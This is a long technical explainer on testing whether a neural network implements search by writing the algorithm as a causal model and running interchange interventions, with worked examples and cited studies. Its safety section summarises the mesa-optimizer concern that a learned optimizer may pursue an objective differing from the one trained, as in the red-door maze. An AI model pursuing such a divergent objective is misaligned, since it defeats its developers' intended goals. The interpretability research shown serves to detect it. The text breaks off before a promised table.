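# How to write a search algorithm as a causal model and test it against a neural network

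## What is being tested, and why must the algorithm be written down first?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them according to fixed weights, usually applies a simple function to each result, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list to the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations, and each position in a list is a neuron. The weights come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them bit by bit until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies what a given activation should stand for, so we can inspect every number in a trained network without knowing what method it uses to reach its answers.

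One possible method is search. Stricter and looser definitions exist, but here a network searches if it represents several possible courses of action, scores them, and takes one based on the scores. The courses of action are candidate plans, a plan's score is its evaluation, the comparison of scores that chooses a plan is the selection step, and the rule that determines the scores is the objective. A network that solves mazes might work this way. It might just as well have learned thousands of local rules, such as "at a junction that looks like this, go left", that produce the same routes.

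The difference matters for safety. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training could produce a network that itself runs a search, which they called a mesa-optimizer, even if its programmers never intended one. Such a network might take extreme actions in pursuit of a high score, and its objective might differ from the one that training rewarded. In their toy example, every door in the training maze is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, the network may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

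"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer by its internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, is good at keeping water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything. The paper leaves open whether search is necessary, or even sufficient, for a system to have a coherent objective. It also says that it is likely to be hard to tell whether a given network is an optimizer, partly because there is no precise general definition.

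Causal abstraction is a framework for getting evidence from inside the network. Researchers write the hypothesised algorithm as a small causal model, match its variables to parts of the network, then make the same change to both to see whether they respond alike. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) sets out the procedure in this order, starting with the hypothesis.

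### Causal models, swaps and the score

A deterministic causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and one rule per variable that computes its value from the values of the others. In the simple cases, which are enough to follow the test, dependence runs one way, from input variables through intermediate variables to an output, so the input determines all the other values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definitions.

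An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a constant and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Each downstream variable then takes the value its own rule gives.

A neural network also fits this definition. Its neurons are the variables, their values are real numbers, and the weights determine the rules. We can compare the network with the hypothesised algorithm, called the high-level model, because we can perform the same operation on both.

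An interchange intervention, or swap, sets an internal variable to the value it took on another input. The researcher runs the model on one input, the source, and records the variable's value, then runs the model on a second input, the base, with the variable held at that value. Many researchers call this "activation patching", but *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, points out that the term is broader, since it also covers setting activations to zero or adding noise. A swap inserts only values that the network produces on some input, but the combination of inserted and original values may be one that no input would produce. In those cases, a swap can reveal something that ordinary testing cannot.

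Performing the same swap in the algorithm and the network requires a mapping between high-level variables and groups of neurons. Researchers call this mapping an alignment, a use of the word unrelated to making AI systems share human aims. An alignment assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups, and leaves the remaining neurons out. It also translates the activations in each group into values of its variable, so that a certain pattern counts as, say, True.

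For swaps, the second part takes almost no extra work once the inputs are matched up. If a group of neurons shows some pattern on an input, and the high-level variable is True on that input, the pattern counts as True. If two inputs give the same pattern but different high-level values, the alignment has failed before anyone swaps anything.

The score for the whole exercise is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, introduced. It is the share of tested swaps after which the network and the high-level model give the same output:

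$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(b,\,s,\,V)\in T}\mathbf{1}\big[\,H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

Here T is the set of tested swaps, b the base, s the source and V the high-level variable to swap. H is the high-level model, N the network, and Π(V) the group of neurons that the alignment assigns to V. H with subscript V←s, applied to b, is the high-level model's output on the base when V has its value from the source. The network's output is defined the same way, with Π(V) in place of V. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't.

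If the base and source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing, and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy measured against the high-level model. Researchers can test every pair when there are only a few inputs, but usually there are far too many, so they test a sample. *PLOT* (2026), a paper on locating such variables, cautions that a high IIA then supports the match on the sampled pairs but does not establish an exact one.

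### One swap from start to finish

The standard teaching example is the hierarchical equality task, which doesn't involve search. The input is four shapes in two pairs, and each shape is a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The right answer is True if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and False if they match within only one.

The obvious algorithm makes three comparisons. As a causal model, it has four input variables, X₁ to X₄. The intermediate variable Y₁ is True if X₁ equals X₂, and Y₂ is True if X₃ equals X₄. The output Z is True if Y₁ equals Y₂.

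Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False, and Z is False. The source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only its second pair matches, so Y₁ is False, Y₂ is True, and Z is False. If we run the base input with Y₂ set to its value from the source, Y₁ stays True, Y₂ becomes True, and Z becomes True. This prediction is useful because neither input yields True by itself. The network would output False if the swap had no effect or simply produced the source's answer.

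Geiger and colleagues hand-built a network to compare with the algorithm. The network takes each shape as two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for the pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for the square, and (0.682, 0.333) for the triangle. Geiger's companion notebook, *Intro to Distributed Alignment Search (DAS)*, gives the exact weights, so readers can work through the swap numerically.

The first layer has eight neurons. Neurons 1 to 4 hold the differences between the first two shapes, with positive and negative differences in separate neurons because the layer replaces negative numbers with zero. All four are zero exactly when the shapes match. Neurons 5 to 8 do the same for the second pair. Write D₁ for the sum of the first four and D₂ for the sum of the last four. The rest of the network computes a score for the answer False,

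|D₁ − D₂| − 0.999999 × (D₁ + D₂),

and compares it with a constant score of 10⁻¹⁴ for the answer True. If both pairs match, both sums are zero, the score for False is zero, and True wins by a hair. If one pair matches, the score for False is a millionth of the other sum, which is small but far above 10⁻¹⁴, so False wins. If neither matches, the subtracted term dominates, the score is negative, and True wins again.

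The alignment assigns neurons 1–4 to Y₁ and neurons 5–8 to Y₂. It leaves out the second layer, which corresponds to nothing in the algorithm.

| Run | Y₁, Y₂ | Z | Neurons 1–4 | Neurons 5–8 | Score for False | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True, False | False | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | 0.0000016 | False |
| Source | False, True | False | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0000016 | False |
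| Base with Y₂ from source | True, True | True | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | True |

Copying neurons 5 to 8 from the source into the base run overwrites the 1.494 and the 0.123. Both sums are then zero and the network outputs True, as the high-level model predicted.

That is one swap of many. Three shapes in four places give 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 pairs of base and source for Y₂, another 6,561 for Y₁, and 531,441 combinations that swap both variables from two separate sources. The network matches the algorithm on all of them because its designers chose the weights to make it do so. In the notebook, the two also match on all 2,048 randomly drawn swaps. A trained network is not guaranteed to match, and according to Geiger and colleagues, inspecting the weights in this task gives no insight into whether the network implements the algorithm.

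### Right on every input, and still a different algorithm

A network can produce perfect outputs without computing them in the obvious way. The 2022 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is logical AND, which takes two inputs and returns True only if both are True. In the high-level model, V₁ carries the first input, V₂ carries the second, and the output is True if both variables are True.

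The network has two hidden neurons, one for each variable. With 1 for True and 0 for False, they compute

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂,

and the network outputs True if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
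| False, False | 0 | 0 | 0 | False |

The network's output is correct on all four inputs. With (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, replacing V₁ with its source value makes it True in the high-level model. V₂ is already True, so the output is True. In the network, the same swap raises h₁ to 0.45 while h₂ stays at 0.50. Their sum is 0.95, so the output is False.

Four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, and with two variables to swap, there are 32 swaps. Six fail. Two of these end at 0.95, like the one above, and the other four end at exactly 1.00, which counts as False because it is not greater than 1. The remaining 26 swaps agree, so the IIA is 81.25%.

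The failure comes from the network's weights. The main contributions of the two inputs, 0.45 and 0.5, do not add up to 1. The network gets (True, True) right only because each hidden neuron also responds slightly to the other input, and these two extra contributions of 0.05 raise the sum above 1. So neither neuron is a clean copy of one input, and swaps that remove the extra contributions reveal this.

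Geiger and colleagues then trained the network for one step on a swap it had failed. The 0.45 became 0.5012 and the 0.5 became 0.5512, while both weights of 0.05 stayed the same. The threshold fell from 1 to 0.9488, h₁ and h₂ each counted slightly more than once in the sum, and IIA rose to 100%. The outputs on the four ordinary inputs did not change. No behavioural test on this task could therefore distinguish the network before the step from the network after it, but the high-level model is an exact abstraction only of the network after the step.

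Language models show the same gap on a larger scale. Mueller and colleagues tested whether they add two-digit numbers by carrying the one. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the carry is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. If a model carries the one, swapping in the source's carry should change its answer from 42 to 32. Llama-3.1 8B answered 96% of the addition questions correctly, and they ran swaps only on questions it answered correctly. Even so, its IIA for the carry variable reached only 65% at the best layer, using distributed alignment search, a method that learns which directions among the activations to swap. Llama may add in some other way, or it may carry the one somewhere the method failed to find. We can't tell which from the percentage alone.

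### Why the model comes first

A network's output after a swap means little without a prediction of what it should be. The high-level model supplies that prediction for every swap.

An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab uses a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, stores the result, and then adds the third. If the base input is 1, 3, 5 and the source input is 4, 5, 6, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's should give (4 + 5) + 5 = 14. If the network instead adds the *last* two numbers first, the same swap should give 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. The two algorithms always agree on ordinary inputs, so we have to write them out to see where they differ.

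Someone who hypothesized only that the network "adds in stages" would have no reason to expect 14, 12 or any other particular output, and could take almost any result as confirmation. Writing the model down also shows which swaps are worth running. Geiger and colleagues illustrate the same idea in their 2021 paper with 1, 2, 3 and 4, 5, 6. For that pair, both orders of addition predict 12, so the swap could not distinguish between them whatever the network output.

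The hypothesis "the network considers several plans and takes the best" is vague because it doesn't specify what to swap or what should happen afterwards. A more precise version has two plans, left and right, with evaluations of 4 and 7 on the base input, and the plan with the higher evaluation wins. If left's evaluation on the source input is 9, swapping it in should make the network go left. If it is 6, the network should still go right, even though its activations have changed. Either prediction can turn out false. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) describes this as ordinary hypothesis testing, in which researchers propose a high-level model and then check whether the network implements it.

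Muratore and Mathis (2026) object to this requirement in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. They observe that IIA depends on the algorithm only through the answer it predicts for each swap. Yet current practice requires investigators to commit to a complete, executable algorithm before they have studied the network. Their alternative requires only a list of the possible answers and a rule for which of them a swap should produce. This is plainly enough for a variable such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The rule is that, after the swap, the answer to the base should be the label at the source's position, and nobody has to explain how the network finds the correct option. On the MIB benchmark, their method performs on par with the usual supervised one when both have the same data and training budget.

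For search, this seems to avoid little work. After someone swaps an evaluation, the expected answer depends on whether the new score beats all the others, so the rule has to include that comparison. An investigator who has written such a rule has already written most of a search algorithm. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge something similar for addition, where listing the answers with and without a carry already requires solving the task.

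The algorithm therefore has to be written down first, which is harder for search than for addition or matching shapes. The first decision is which variables to use, including whether each plan gets its own variable, whether its evaluation gets another, and what represents the choice. The model also has to handle loops, because a search may take three steps on one input and thirty on another, while many networks have the same number of layers for every input. The last decision is the level of detail. The model can include every comparison between plans, or variables can be dropped and merged until little more than the winner is left. Each of these decisions changes which swaps are possible and what output each should produce, so two people who agree that a network searches can test the same network and reach different conclusions.

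## Which variables stand for the plans, the evaluations and the choice?

The right variables depend on what counts as search, which researchers disagree about. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A causal model of such a system needs variables for the options, something that represents the objective, and a score for each option. It also needs a variable for the chosen option, because without one we can't use the model to predict what the network should do after a swap.

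The definition in *What's General-Purpose Search* (Wentworth, 2022) requires much less. A general-purpose search takes a problem or goal from a broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. Evaluation comes in afterwards, when someone checks whether the search worked. A causal model built on this definition could have one variable for the goal and one for the plan, with none in between. It would predict only that changing the goal produces a plan for the new goal.

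Wentworth doesn't specify how the search works internally because efficient searches rarely go through whole plans. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries will first look for a free hour, then pick a store close to where they'll be. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, gets from Los Angeles to Seattle by building routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, and using rough estimates of the remaining distance to decide which ones to extend, rather than by comparing complete routes. We could still write the grocery search as a causal model with one variable for the free hour and another for the store, where swapping the hour should change the store, but no variable would be the score of a complete plan.

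A network can meet either definition without meeting the other. A network that scores three routes by a fixed rule meets the first, at least on a generous reading of "explicitly", but it can't take a new goal. A network that plans like the shopper meets the second but would fail a test for one score per plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a third definition in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the plans influence its actions. The usual definition in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is close to this but also requires an explicit model of the environment. In a causal model, this third definition adds a variable for each plan's predicted outcome, between the plan and its score.

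In the short talk *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, Garriga-Alonso stated the hypothesis that the network contains candidate plans, along with evaluations of how well each serves the objective. This is almost the form that a causal model needs. Garriga-Alonso proposed finding both the plans and the evaluations with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from the activations.

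Any such list of variables is likely to have problems. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) points out that the candidates in a search may not be solutions. A chess player might search through threats, each of which rules out many moves, without ever listing the moves. The target is a location on the map in A* and an evaluation function in Monte Carlo tree search, which many game-playing programs use, but nobody knows what form it would take in a search that a network learned by itself.

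They also warn that experiments often test something narrower than the hypothesis. An experiment meant to test whether "the network proposes candidates" may only test whether "the network proposes candidates in a format that this method can find", and a negative result is then evidence against only the narrower claim. Likewise, a network that fails the test of the model below may still search with other variables.

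### Three plans and eight swaps

The model takes four inputs: a number w, called the cost weight, and three plans. Each plan consists of a gain, a cost and a first action, which is left, right or straight. The rules are:

Eᵢ = gainᵢ − w × costᵢ

S = the index of the highest E

output = the first action of plan S

E₁, E₂ and E₃ are the evaluations, S is the choice, and w sets the objective, since it says how much a unit of cost counts against a unit of gain. Here are the two inputs to swap between, with each plan written as (gain, cost, first action):

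| | w | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 | E₁, E₂, E₃ | S | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | (8, 3, left) | (6, 2, right) | (9, 7, straight) | 5, 4, 2 | 1 | left |
| Source | 3 | (4, 3, right) | (9, 2, straight) | (5, 2, left) | −5, 3, −1 | 2 | straight |

Eight variables can be swapped one at a time. In each case the model runs on the base with one value from the source:

| Swapped variable | Value from the source | E₁, E₂, E₃ after the swap | S | Output |
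|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | (4, 3, right) | 1, 4, 2 | 2 | right |
| Plan 2 | (9, 2, straight) | 5, 7, 2 | 2 | straight |
| Plan 3 | (5, 2, left) | 5, 4, 3 | 1 | left |
| E₁ | −5 | −5, 4, 2 | 2 | right |
| E₂ | 3 | 5, 3, 2 | 1 | left |
| E₃ | −1 | 5, 4, −1 | 1 | left |
| S | 2 | 5, 4, 2 | 2 | right |
| w | 3 | −1, 0, −12 | 2 | right |

Swapping plan 2 and swapping its score, E₂, give different outputs. In the source, plan 2 scored 9 − 3 × 2 = 3. If we copy the plan into the base, the rule for E₂ runs again with the base's cost weight, and the plan scores 9 − 1 × 2 = 7. It wins, so the output becomes its first action, straight. If we copy only E₂, the base's own plan 2 gets the source's score of 3 instead of 4, plan 1 still wins with 5, and the output stays left. Copying both also gives left, because the copied score overrides the rule. So if a group of neurons holds a plan together with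 its finished score, swapping the group should give left, and someone who had labelled it "plan 2" would expect straight and record a failure.

Four of the eight swaps produce the output "right". Because IIA compares only outputs, we can't use this pair of inputs to distinguish plan 1, E₁, S and w. A researcher who found the neurons for S but thought they represented E₁ would see a perfect match.

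A second source helps separate the variables. Let w be 3 again, with plans (12, 2, straight), (7, 2, left) and (13, 1, right). The scores are 6, 1 and 10, so S is 3. Swapping w into the same base gives right, as before. Swapping E₁ gives left, because plan 1 now has a score of 6, which is still the highest. Swapping S gives straight, the first action of the base's plan 3. Swapping plan 1 also gives straight, so another pair is needed to separate it from S. No single pair can give a different prediction for each of the four variables, because there are only three possible outputs.

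Three of the eight swaps in the table don't change the output, which stays "left". A group of neurons with no influence on the network's output would pass all three and so score 37.5%. Almost any alignment would score well on a test made up mostly of such swaps, so the test needs enough pairs in which the predicted output differs from the base's.

### Slots or a set

The example keeps each plan in its own slot, but the network might not. Suppose a source has the same w and the same three plans as the base, but in the order (6, 2, right), (9, 7, straight), (8, 3, left). Swapping slot 1 into the base replaces (8, 3, left) with a second copy of (6, 2, right). The scores become 4, 4 and 2, so the output is right whichever copy is chosen. If the network instead stores plans by content, with no order, the matching swap replaces the base's entry for (6, 2, right) with the source's entry for the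 same plan. The two entries are identical, so the output stays left.

An unordered set is awkward to write as a causal model. One variable could hold the whole set, but then you couldn't swap one plan by itself. Or every possible plan could have its own variable, with a special value for "not under consideration". That is practical if a plan is one of three actions, but not if it is ten moves in four directions, which gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible plans. Slots keep the model small, but they require a rule for which plan goes in which slot on every input.

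If the input lists the options, their order in the list supplies that rule, though the neurons that handle a given option may still differ between inputs. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and computes a separate list of activations at each one, so the position where it handles the second option depends on how long the question is. Mueller and colleagues therefore allow an alignment to use a different token position for each input.

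Multiple-choice questions resemble the three-plan example. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) studied two language models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, on questions with four options. At the line break after each option, a probe could usually predict whether the model would choose that option, which makes the signal there a candidate for Eᵢ.

To test it, they exchanged the labels of two options, so that "(A) white, (B) grey" became "(B) white, (A) grey". They then copied the signal from the first prompt into the second in two ways: by content, from white to white, and by label, from A to A. Their measure is 0 if copying the signal has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the first prompt's answer. In Llama, copying by content scored −0.01 and copying by label scored 0.87. In Qwen, the scores were 0.05 and 0.45.

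Wong and colleagues conclude that the signal is tied to the label. The three-plan model suggests a simpler reading, in which the signal is an ordinary score for each option. This predicts both results, at least in direction. Copying by content gives white a score it already has, so nothing should change. Copying by label gives grey the high score and white the low one, so grey wins. Grey is now labelled A, so the answer should be A, as it was for the first prompt.

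Copying the entire activation at the line break, instead of only the probe's signal, gave a result of 1.02 in Llama when matched by content. This fits the difference between swapping E₂ and swapping plan 2. An evaluation score on its own has no label, but the full activation apparently brings its old label with it, as a swapped plan brings its first action.

### An index or the plan itself

S is the number of the winning slot. The model could instead copy the winning plan into a variable and read the output from there. The two versions always agree on ordinary inputs but can differ after a swap. For example, swapping in the source's index, 2, selects the base's plan 2, which goes right, while swapping in the source's winning plan, (9, 2, straight), gives straight.

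Language models seem to use both, one after the other. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asked what one of them believes a container holds. In their example, the base's answer is coffee and the source's is tea. They replaced the base's activation at the last token with the source's, one layer at a time. After layer 56, this changed the output to tea, so the last token already held the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the output to beer, which is the answer to neither question. Tea is the first drink mentioned in the source story, and beer is the first in the base story. The middle layers hold something like "the first one", which the network later uses to look up the drink in the base story.

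In the three-plan example, the base gives left and the source gives straight, but swapping S gives right. As in the shape-matching task, an answer that neither input gives by itself is strong evidence, and here it is evidence for an index.

Mueller and colleagues built the same distinction into their benchmark. Their high-level model for multiple-choice questions has one variable for the position of the correct option and another for the answer letter. They changed both the order of the options and the letters between base and source, so the two variables predict different outputs. With distributed alignment search, the position variable reached 91% at the best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, 93% in Gemma-2 2B and 100% in Qwen-2.5 0.5B on simple questions about colours. On school science questions it reached 84% in Llama and 88% in Gemma.

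These are good scores for an index, but they aren't evidence of search. In that high-level model, the rule for the position variable is a lookup table from questions to correct positions. The model would make the same prediction for every swap whether the network found the position by comparing four scores, by detecting a repeated word, or in some other way. Showing that the network searches requires evidence for both S and the evaluations that determine it.

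An index may also work only for short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) compares three ways a language model could retrieve an item from its input, each written as a causal model with a single internal variable. Suppose the base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" and the source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

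If the variable is a position, the swap inserts "second" and the output is jam, the second item in the base. If it is the name in the question, the swap inserts "Ann" and the output is ale, which Ann loves in the base. If it is a pointer to the answer word, the swap inserts a pointer to "pie" and the output is pie. If the swap has no effect, the output is still tea. Because these four outputs differ, one pair of inputs can distinguish the three models from one another and from a failed swap.

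With 20 items in the list, position explained the output well near the beginning and the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of cases, and many other answers came from neighbouring positions. A model that mixes all three mechanisms matched the output probabilities of Gemma-2 2B with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A model that uses only position scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all items as equally likely. These results come from a retrieval task rather than search, but a network that chooses among 20 plans faces the same retrieval problem. A test that identifies the winning plan only by its index might fail even if the network scored all 20 plans, because the network may retrieve the winner through a mixture of mechanisms.

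Storing the plan itself also has a drawback. If the output depends only on the winning plan, swapping that plan always produces the source's output, but so would swapping the finished answer, so the test can't distinguish the two. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had this problem with their pointer, since a pointer to "pie" and the word "pie" lead to the same output. They solved it by using sources whose answer doesn't occur in the base. If that answer is "cod", a pointer has nothing to refer to in the base, while a copied answer still produces "cod". The model did not output the missing word when they tested the layer they were studying, but it did one layer later.

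For plans, we could distinguish the plan from the answer by varying what the input asks for, for example the first action on some inputs and the second on others. Suppose the source asks for the first action and the base asks for the second. Swapping in the source's plan should then give the second action of the source's winning plan, while swapping in its answer should give the first.

Finally, a probe can find the choice in a place where swapping the signal doesn't change the answer. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, a probe applied right after the last option could read the winning option's position, but swapping the signal there had almost no effect on the answer. The swap changed the answer only at the last token before the answer letter. The early signal could be a by-product, or the network could keep a second copy that the swap missed, but in either case the early signal doesn't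 qualify as S.

### An objective that inputs can change

Because w is part of the input, its value can differ between two inputs, and a swap can put the value from one into the run on the other. This swap should change the scores of all three plans at once, which swapping a single evaluation cannot do.

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), also by Wentworth, builds a safety proposal on such a variable. If a network has a search process that accepts different goals, researchers could find where the goal goes in and replace it with one they want. In the comments, a critic distinguishes a system that passes goals to a search subroutine from a system that is itself a search for one fixed goal. Swaps can change the goal in the first kind of system but not in the second, because there the goal has the same value on every input.

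A fixed objective therefore belongs in the rules of the high-level model. If w is always 1, the rule is Eᵢ = gainᵢ − costᵢ, and the source's scores become 1, 7 and 3 instead of −5, 3 and −1. Swapping E₂ now gives plan 2 a score of 7, the same as swapping the whole plan. The two swaps output "right" and "straight" respectively, and differ only in the first action. A test on this network could establish that it compares scores, but swapping the scores would not show what they measure.

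A network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, may be of this kind. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reports that the network's preference for shorter paths is implicit in how it plans. The paper nevertheless classifies the network as a mesa-optimizer and points to a value function that the network learned. Whether an implicit preference counts as "explicitly represented" is a matter of definition. A swap test would need to copy an activation that encodes the preference for shorter paths, and there is none.

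Splitting the plan variable can sometimes help identify a fixed objective. In the red-door mazes of Hubinger and colleagues, plans get the same scores in training whether the objective is to reach a door or to reach something red, so swapping scores or whole plans can't separate the two objectives. Splitting each plan into two variables can, with one for whether it reaches a door and one for the colour of what it reaches. Suppose the base plan leads to a red door and the source plan leads to a grey wall. Replacing only the base plan's colour with the source plan's gives a plan that leads to a grey door, which no training maze contains. This plan scores high if the objective is to reach a door and low if it is to reach something red. The test works only if the network stores the two facts separately, but it doesn't require a maze with a door that isn't red.

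Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system uses in its own computation from its behavioural objective, which an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even an object that computes nothing, such as a brick, has a behavioural objective. The colour swap targets the objective used in the computation, since it changes what goes into the score inside the network.

If inputs can change the objective, it may also act in more than one place. The critic of Wentworth's proposal argues that efficient searches rely on shortcuts that suit one goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish. Its shortcuts for judging whether a move helps to win would be of little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replies that shortcuts depend mostly on the environment and much less on the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide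 to any destination. If the critics are right about a particular network, changing w only where the scores are computed would leave the old shortcuts in place, and the output might fit neither goal. An alignment for w would then have to cover every place that uses it.

### Plans in the input or plans from the network

The example is unusually easy to test because its input lists the plans. But this also means that swapping plan 2 has the same predicted output as running the base input with (9, 2, straight) as its second plan. The same is true of the other two plans and of w. These four swaps give evidence about the network's internals only if the researcher performs them on later activations, where the network may have its own copy of the swapped value. But swapping S sets it to 2 while plan 1 still has the highest score, which no input can do.

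Outside such experiments, a network usually has to come up with its own plans. The high-level model then needs a rule for which plans the network considers on each input, and this rule could be harder to guess than the rest of the model. The critic of Wentworth's proposal finds it plausible that a network considers 10 plans, or even a million, and takes the best, but says that most of finding a good plan would then consist of coming up with the candidates. A researcher who lists the options in the prompt has done this part for the network and can test only the scoring and the choice.

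It may be unclear what a plan looks like inside the network. Bush and colleagues tested whether a network that plays Sokoban on an 8 by 8 board stores a sequence of actions such as "up, up, left". They trained probes to predict the action the network would take one to ten steps later. These probes did only slightly better than probes given only the board.

Other probes worked much better. For each square, they could decode the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the next box will leave it. Each value is one of the four directions or "never". So a plan in this network is a map of 128 values, two for each square, which leaves the order of the moves implicit.

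The map can hold only one value of each kind per square, so it can't hold two candidate plans that cross the same square in different directions. In one of the paper's examples, a tempting but impossible route appears first and a longer one then replaces it. If candidate plans replace one another like this, the high-level model needs variables for successive steps instead of three slots side by side.

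Instead of writing a rule for generating plans, we can read the plans from the network with probes and feed them to the high-level model. Bush and colleagues trained their probes by labelling each board with what the network went on to do, but this labels only the plan the network carried out, because a rejected plan never shows up in its behaviour. Probes trained this way may still detect a rejected plan if the network stores both kinds in the same form, as the abandoned route suggests. If it stores them differently, the search will look like a single plan with no alternatives.

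### Ties

"The index of the highest E" is an incomplete rule because two plans can tie for the highest score. With the same base but a cost weight of 2, plan 1 scores 8 − 6 = 2, plan 2 scores 6 − 4 = 2, and plan 3 scores −5. The model then needs a rule for choosing between left and right, which the definition of search doesn't provide.

Ties are common when scores are small whole numbers. If three scores are drawn at random from ten equally likely values, the top score is shared 14.5% of the time. A rule such as "the lowest index wins" gives a prediction in every case, but a network that breaks ties the other way will fail the swaps where top scores tie, even if it evaluates plans exactly as the causal model does. An unordered set has no lowest index, so its tie-breaking rule would have to use a property of the plans themselves, such as lower cost.

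The simplest solution is to leave ties out of the test. Near-ties are harder to exclude, because a network's scores are rarely exact and it may treat 5 and 4.9 as equal. Whether the causal model should keep such scores or only their order is a question about its level of detail. The other option is to study tie-breaking itself. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) does this in a setting without explicit plans. It asks language models to pick a number from a range where any number is acceptable, and looks for the neurons that shift the choice. If a network consistently prefers one of several equally good plans, the preference comes from something the evaluations leave out, and an otherwise correct search model needs another variable or rule to account for it.

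## Which rival algorithms must the search model be told apart from?

A swap is evidence for search only if some other plausible algorithm predicts a different output, so we must also write the other algorithms as causal models with their own variables and rules. In the three-plan example, search picks the plan with the highest score and outputs that plan's first action. At least four other algorithms could be mistaken for search in this example.

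### Four rivals

The simplest rival is a learned heuristic with a single internal variable, A, which holds the answer. A lookup table from inputs to actions determines the value of A. This model covers any collection of shortcuts because it does not specify how the network computes A.

A running comparison goes through the plans in order and keeps a record of the best one so far. The record Bᵢ holds an index and a score:

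B₁ = (1, E₁)

Bᵢ = (i, Eᵢ) if Eᵢ is higher than the score in Bᵢ₋₁, and otherwise Bᵢ₋₁

output = first action of the plan in B₃

Most definitions would count this as search. But someone who tests only for three scores side by side might miss it and conclude that the network doesn't search.

A threshold rule picks the first plan that scores above some value, say 2.5, or plan 3 if none does. It scores plans but never compares them with one another.

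The last rival scores actions directly, without representing any plans. It computes Q_left, Q_right and Q_straight from the input and takes the action with the highest score. To make this rival hard to rule out, suppose each action's score always equals the score of the best plan that starts with that action.

On ordinary inputs, three of these rivals always give the same answer as search (except when there are ties), and the threshold rule often does. To tell them apart, we can swap values into the earlier base input from three sources, which are A and B from the earlier example and a new one, C.

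| Input | Scores of plans 1, 2, 3 | Their first actions | Search's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5, 4, 2 | left, right, straight | left |
| Source A | −5, 3, −1 | right, straight, left | straight |
| Source B | 6, 1, 10 | straight, left, right | right |
| Source C | 12, 9, 0 | straight, left, right | straight |

As before, swapping in the selection index S from source A gives "right". A stored answer from the same source gives "straight", and so does the action-score model, because it chooses an action. But the running comparison and the threshold rule both end with the index of a plan, so they also predict "right".

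Failing to get "right" anywhere in the network is evidence against search. Seeing "straight" at one place is not, because a network that searches also has to hold its finished answer somewhere, as Llama did in the later layers in the experiments by Prakash and colleagues.

The best single swap in this example is E₂ from source C. In the search model, plan 2's score rises from 4 to 9, so plan 2 wins and the output is "right". All four rivals predict "left":

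- The stored-answer model has no score to swap, so nothing changes.
- In the running comparison, the neurons that we took for E₂ may hold B₂, the best of the first two plans. In source C that is plan 1 with a score of 12, so plan 1 wins.
- Under the threshold rule, plan 1 still scores 5, and the rule never gets to plan 2.
- In the action-score model, the matching neurons hold Q_right. Its value in source C is 0, because the plan that goes right there is the worst one.

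If the network outputs "left", other swaps can show which rival fits. The table gives each model's prediction when we swap whatever that model holds in the place the search model labels S, E₂ or E₃.

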